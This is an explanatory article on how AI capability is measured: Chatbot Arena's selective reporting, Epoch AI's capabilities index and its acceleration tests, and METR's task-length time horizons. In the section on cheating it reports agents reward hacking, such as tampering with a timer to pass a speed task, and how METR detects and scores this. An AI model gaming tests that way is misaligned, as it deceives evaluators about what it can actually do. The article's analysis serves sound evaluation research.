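Chance becomes a bias when developers can choose which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, a website now run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. Users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into scores R, where the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

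A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. The expected excess is about 1.5 standard errors for ten equal versions and about 2.0 for 27.

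To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

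The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. The paper by Singh and colleagues reports simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on LMArena's site.

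LMArena is right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. But a company may also choose the version that best suits the site's voters even though another version is better at other work, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best models, which is reasonable if the goal is to please those voters. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until the models receive enough new votes, but it still lets companies test several versions privately.

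### Wrong levels and false trends

When two models take the same test, the difference between their scores has two parts:

measured gain = real gain + change in the error

An error that is the same for every model cancels out when their scores are compared. This is roughly what happened with ImageNet, where the choice of images moved all the scores by a similar amount. An error creates a false trend only if it grows as newer models come out.

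| Fault | Could it create a false trend? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Test measures the wrong ability | Yes, if developers train for the test | Clearer definitions, comparison with real work |
| Contamination | Yes, as questions and answers spread online | Private or fresh questions |
| Long use of one test set | Yes, but ImageNet shows little sign of it | Fresh questions |
| Faulty questions | Rarely alone, but they can hide progress near the top | Audits and corrected versions |
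| Harness and budget | Yes, if newer models get better conditions | Running older models again under the same conditions |
| Sampling error | Slightly, because record scores include lucky ones | More questions and repeated runs |
| Selective reporting | Yes, if companies test more versions over time | Publishing every result, collecting new votes |

Record scores drift upwards because each new model is another chance for a lucky result. If 20 equally good models each have a standard error of 1.5 points from run to run, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. That can change which company is in first place, but it can't explain a rise of 57 points in eight months, as on SWE-bench Pro. Contamination and copying could explain more of it, but none of the audits measured how much.

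Private tests mainly protect against contamination, and the protection is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but had to send its questions to the companies whose models they were testing. They therefore held back extra problems in case the main set leaked. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their process.

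New questions deal with both contamination and long use, but the ImageNet study shows that matching the difficulty of an old test is hard. If the new questions are harder, a drop in scores can look like evidence of memorisation. Models released before the old test can't have seen either set, so testing them helps check whether the two are equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models and found little difference between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k.

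Some developers keep updating their tests. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adjusts the limits on time, memory and processing power, fixes faulty tasks and removes those that have become too easy. These changes address several faults, but scores from different versions are no longer comparable. Removing easy tasks lowers the average score, so a chart that combined two versions could show a decline while models were improving. To relate scores from the two versions, testers have to rerun some older models on the new one.

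## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Researchers can also link dozens of benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used such links to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did the study, and Google DeepMind funded it. The scale includes Google DeepMind's own models.

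A test does little to distinguish models that all score near zero or near the maximum. Two early language models, for example, would both score 0% on FrontierMath even if one was much better than the other. Tests with overlapping levels of difficulty can together cover the full range from weak models to strong ones.

### The formula

For each model and benchmark, the method predicts a score from three numbers:

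score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The more the questions vary in difficulty, the smaller α is and the more slowly scores climb as capability rises. If the questions are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

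Ho and colleagues estimate C at 1.60 for GPT-4 (2023) and 2.65 for GPT-5 (2025). Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty D of 2.0 and a slope α of 3. For GPT-4, α(C − D) is 3 × (1.60 − 2.0) = −1.2, which gives a predicted score of 23%. For GPT-5, it is 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.95, which gives 88%. The table also includes a much harder invented benchmark and WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday language understanding with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on this scale.

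| Benchmark | D | α | GPT-4, predicted | GPT-5, predicted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% | 10 |
| Invented example | 2.0 | 3 | 23% | 88% | 64 |
| Harder invented example | 4.0 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.6 |

The difference in capability is 1.05 in every row, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly.

### How the fit links models that share no test

Turned around, the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

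C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A new model took only a hard test and scored 70%. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 3, the third model's capability is 0.73 units above the easy test's difficulty and 0.46 below the hard test's, and the new model's capability is 0.28 above the hard test's difficulty. The new model is therefore about 1.5 units more capable than the old one, although they have no test in common.

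With only one linking model, any error in its scores would directly affect the comparison. The real data have many links, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to cover every model on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, while the other scores came from outside sources that often used different harnesses. When a model had several results from different set-ups, the researchers used the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often.

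A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. It uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also has no effect on the predictions. So Ho and colleagues fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using a different benchmark as the anchor made little difference to their results.

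The fit accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but not to predict which of two similar models will score higher on a particular test. The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but lucky guesses often raise the minimum and faulty questions often lower the maximum.

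### The trend in the index

To measure progress, Ho and colleagues looked only at models that were more capable than any yet released. Since 2023, the top capability score has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a year at that rate would raise a score from 10% to 37%, from 50% to 84%, or from 90% to 98%. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate to 0.42 units a year.

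The ECI uses the same kind of scale with larger numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the original study, so one unit equals about 24 index points and 0.55 units equals about 13. On Epoch AI's current page, which uses data from September 2026, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

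Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record in these data, 162.5, in June 2026. The next three models are within 1.4 points of it, or about five weeks of progress at the current rate. Each of the four scores has a 90% confidence interval about six points wide, so the models' order is uncertain. New test results can also change the scores of old models. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 data GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead.

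If the trend since September 2024 continued, the record would reach about 170 at the start of 2027. Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model at that date is 166 to 176. According to Ho and colleagues, extrapolating the earlier trend in September 2024 would have produced a forecast slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

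To look for a break in the trend, Epoch AI checked whether a bent line fitted the scores of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 better than a straight one. For each of 5,000 possible dates, the researchers fitted two straight lines that met at that date, and they kept the date with the smallest squared error, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

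A bent line almost always fits better than a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two fits using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters and on which lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 record models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

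This is fairly good evidence of a change, but its size and date are quite uncertain. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Ho and colleagues also found that a similar method can raise false alarms. On artificial data in which progress never accelerated, their test detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below their threshold of 2. They recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

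The best-fitting date for the break is April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, but they may still have caused it. The method forces the lines before and after the break to meet, and may therefore have placed the break too early. Epoch AI's current page fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models is steeper and is almost five points higher in September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines would cross in about February 2024. A sudden jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore look like a bend in the spring.

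Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a broader test, comparing eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential and a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is stricter than checking how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to, since a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still predict badly.

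The researchers applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which contains unusual machine-learning problems. They found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate.

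A single straight line best predicted the WeirdML V2 results. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. If so, the acceleration came from the kinds of work developers trained models to do and did not spread evenly to others. But the WeirdML V2 data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend.

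The support from three of the four measures is also weaker than it sounds, because the mathematics index and the ECI both draw on FrontierMath and two other mathematics tests. A jump on those tests would raise both indices. The time horizon uses separate tasks, so its agreement with the ECI is more informative, although these are mostly software tasks.

### One ability or several

The formula gives each model a single number for capability, although models clearly have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The researchers kept a single number mainly because it was the simplest version of the method to try. They also point out that it predicts most benchmarks well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts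 for an average of 81% of the variation.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on other data, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Zhu used factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. The main pattern accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, below the 1.57 needed to stand out from random data, so by this test one ability is enough to explain how the scores vary together.

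In a second test, which gave a different result, Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. The average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared for most of the benchmarks that do not imitate paid work. However, it appeared only with linear models; the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

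Zhu's results also suggest that a single ability looks so dominant partly because newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which makes scores rise together in any collection of models from different years. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted for it, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real fall.

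An index meant to chart progress since 2023 should capture this shared improvement. The index is much less useful for choosing between two models from the same month, because they share most of that improvement and differ mainly in particular skills. Zhu draws a similar conclusion and recommends that leaderboards continue to report benchmarks separately.

A much larger study found both a general ability and more specific ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They used the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures of ability. They preferred the structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. On answers not used to fit it, this structure gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance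 of being correct than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone.

Hardy and colleagues call the assumption of a single dimension untenable, but they describe the general factor as strong and stable. It rose consistently with model size, while the separate factor for following instructions did not and depended mainly on how developers had tuned the model. Two models with the same general ability could therefore differ widely in how well they do what a user asks. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, and none are leading closed models, so the exact structure may not carry over to the ECI.

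Both studies support using the index as a rough summary, but they also give evidence that it is incomplete. A version with several dimensions would capture more but need more data. Only a fifth of the possible scores are available, and fitting even a single dimension requires estimating 253 numbers from them.

### Which benchmarks count

The choice of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of the work that has economic value. Only about a quarter of the 38 benchmarks consist mainly of mathematics or programming, but these subjects have more influence on the ranking of today's best models than that share suggests. A benchmark affects a model's estimated capability mostly when the model's score is near the middle of the range. At a score of 98%, a small change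 in capability moves the score about one-thirteenth as much as it does at 50%. Older tests of language and common sense therefore do little to separate the best models, whose order depends largely on harder tests, many of them in mathematics and programming.

Weights can also change for arbitrary reasons. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark's influence would roughly double, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. This happens because the fit uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable.

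To see how much the choice of benchmarks affects the trend, Ho and colleagues removed random groups of them 100 times. The trend stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. But random removal leaves the mix of subjects roughly the same, so an index made mostly of tests in law, medicine or office work might rise at a different rate.

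They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for well-known tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the gap could easily have been chance. Training for famous tests is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend. The comparison is weaker evidence about training for whole subjects, because a model trained heavily on programming would improve on both famous and obscure programming tests.

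Epoch AI acknowledges the same limit in its work on acceleration. Developers have deliberately targeted mathematics and programming, where many tasks can be verified. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### A scale without a natural unit

Nothing fixes the size of a unit of capability the way the freezing and boiling points of water can fix the size of a degree. Under the formula, a one-unit increase in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^α, or about 2.7 on WinoGrande. This precise meaning depends on the researchers' choice of an S-shaped curve and a particular anchor.

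A different scale can make exactly the same predictions. Replace each capability with c = e^C and each difficulty with d = e^D, and the formula becomes

score = c^α/(c^α + d^α)

On the new scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 5.0 and GPT-5 has 14.2, but their predicted scores on the example benchmark are still 23% and 88%. Progress that was a straight line of 0.55 units a year on the original scale is now a steep exponential curve, growing by 73% a year. It is impossible to tell from any set of benchmark scores which scale is right. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well.

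The claim that AI capability is "growing linearly" depends on the index's scale, because stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. The claim that progress suddenly changed speed is more robust. If the speed of progress doubled overnight, the slope would double at that moment on any smoothly stretched version of the scale, so the trend line would still have a sharp corner. But only a few models set records each year, which is too few to tell a sharp corner from a gradual bend, and a gradual bend could disappear on another scale.

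By the index's method, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel more gradual, and warn that their estimates for older models are less reliable. Equal increases on the scale may also not mean equal increases in usefulness.

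They propose two ways to make the numbers easier to interpret. One is to compare gains with the gap between two familiar models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizon, with which it correlates strongly (R² = 0.85). A steady gain of 0.55 units a year then corresponds to the time horizon growing more than sevenfold each year.

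## Measuring models by the length of the tasks they complete

METR measures models in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than points on an index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR published the first horizons in March 2025. Horizons rise along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, and forecasters have extended that line to predict when AI will do weeks or months of work unaided. When researchers have checked these results, the growth rate has held up fairly well, but the estimates for individual models have not.

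### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a computer can score. The version in use for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longest, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took people almost 24 hours on average.

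METR then hires skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

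The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same one as in the ECI, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' scores. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate.

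Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For an 80% chance of success, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or 1.39:

0.6 × log₂(320/t) = 1.39

log₂(320/t) = 2.31

t = 320/2^2.31 ≈ 65 minutes

The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
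| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 92% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 21 hours 20 minutes | 23% |

Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) acknowledges that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

This may help explain why the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, while the 80% horizon barely moved. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

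### Three versions of the measure

METR has changed the tasks twice, so horizons from different versions are not directly comparable.

| Version | Published | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | March 2025 | 170 | about 7 months since 2019 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | about 230 | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
| Time Horizon 2 (TH2) | 20 November 2026 | adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | about 3.6 months |

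The March 2025 paper predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind that forecast had taken people eight hours or less, and METR was starting to run out of tasks that the best models could not do.

Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes without any change to the model.

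In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

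*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons from METR's chart as of April 2026: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

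TH2 was METR's response to that ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the 89 and 131 days in the January table, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed or sped up, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

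### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that a program cannot easily mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports both results.

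One likely reason is that these tasks are not verifiable, which makes reinforcement learning hard to apply. For example, people may disagree about whether a model has chosen a good research question, and may not know for months whether the choice was right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

Two kinds of task are too few to show how far behind models are in judgment generally. METR's staff also have demanding standards for evaluations that many competent programmers might not meet. Still, these results are a reason not to apply the 3.6-month doubling time to work of this kind. A model could double its horizon on checkable tasks several times and remain poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

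### Too few long tasks

METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon each time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 on Time Horizon 1.1 was 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

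A few tasks can therefore change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. Excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few machine-learning research problems. It passed one of these in every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. This could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar problems elsewhere. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks matter.

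The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its performance improves. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The real model sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

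METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. The method that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every model the same slope. Estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and 2 for its 80% horizon, generally within the original margins of error. The choice of method had less effect on estimates for models closer to the middle of the task range. It is therefore a serious problem for estimating the best model's horizon, but a smaller one for measuring the trend since 2019.

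### When a model cheats

Some agents pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, a practice known as reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people then decide how to score them.

How evaluators score cheating can affect a model's measured horizon more than any improvement in the model. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

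The range is wide because the higher figure lies far outside the data. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours depends on extending the curve to tasks nine times as long. With a slope of 0.6, a model that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 13 hours, while one that passes 90% of them has a horizon of about 200 hours. Changing the scores on a few long tasks can shift the estimated horizon in this way.

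Neither counting a model's cheating attempts as failures nor counting them as successes is clearly right. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. But if they count as successes, the model gets credit for a task it has not shown it can do. Making tests harder to cheat on would be a better solution than any scoring rule.

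### How long the tasks really take people

The method treats each task's length as exact, but people's times vary a lot. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. A task may be recorded at 20 hours partly because the people who tried it happened to be slow. The longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than recorded, which would make the best models' estimated horizons too long. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

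Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimates in the other direction. METR averages only the successful times, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) took failures into account and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times also widened the margins of error by 14%. If all the recorded times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

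In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the doubling time stays the same. An error of that size would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months at the TH2 rate.

That argument works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. If the time an average professional would need grows as the recorded time to the power of 1.1, each recorded doubling would equal 1.1 real doublings, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

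In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a good reason to distrust the hours on the chart, but the bias could explain the trend only if it were large and changed steadily with task length.

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but calls human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. METR's results partly support his objection. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must therefore explain much of why it could do some tasks and not others. Success does fall as tasks get longer, so human time is still useful for predicting average success, but it poorly predicts whether a model will complete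 a particular task.

### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons from benchmarks in other fields. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Witkin doesn't accept this as independent support. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his critique, he points out that many of the human times in these fields are guesses by annotators. He also argues that the other tests' tasks are unrealistic in the same way as METR's, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, the trends could agree because the tests share the same faults. In its 2025 paper, METR itself found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on its own tasks, and attributed the difference to the annotators' time estimates that came with the benchmark.

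The similar trends are still some evidence that growth is not limited to METR's task collection. They are weaker evidence about work that no automatic test covers, because METR could include only fields that had a benchmark.

### Exponential growth or a plateau

METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. On the best-fitting curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow.

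The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because it has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, which gave the most influence to the latest models, with the longest horizons. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so the same proportional error counts equally for early and recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

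Later models provide a better test of the S-curve. A curve of this kind levels off at twice the height it had when it was growing fastest. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released on either side of June 2025, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes on the original tasks, so the curve should level off at roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, although its margin of error included that limit. The margin of error for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, was entirely above it. Even allowing for the change of tasks, the simple S-curve now looks wrong.

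Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning training:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

They argue that progress can look exponential even if each technique eventually levels off, as long as a new one arrives in time. In their fit, growth in basic ability peaked in November 2024 and growth from reasoning was due to peak in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then falls below it. The doubling time in the November update is evidence against an early plateau, but a single rate fitted to several years of models can hide a slowdown in the last few months.

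Other forecasters have drawn different conclusions from the same horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth models fitted Time Horizon 1.1 about equally well but produced very different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

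*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's charts probably understate progress because they require the same success rate at every task length. People also fail at long tasks, so a model could match them while succeeding less than half the time. Measured against people's success rates, models would reach human level on these software tasks in early or late 2026, depending on how skilled the people were. The 444-billion-minute figure is a sign that this measure becomes unstable when a model is close to human level.

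Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, even though their simplest curve failed. The horizons are good evidence of rapid growth from 2019 to 2026. How long that growth continues depends on whether developers find further improvements as large as reasoning training, which a curve fitted to past models cannot show.

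### What a horizon of sixteen hours does not mean

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 16 hours refers to the time a person would need for the tasks. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model also may not reliably complete shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be a little over 3 hours, and it would still fail some tasks that take a person minutes.

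A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A 16-hour task on METR's scale may also take an experienced employee much less than two days. METR timed workers who came to each task with little background, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the system may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that rate, the expert would finish a 16-hour task in about an hour and a half.

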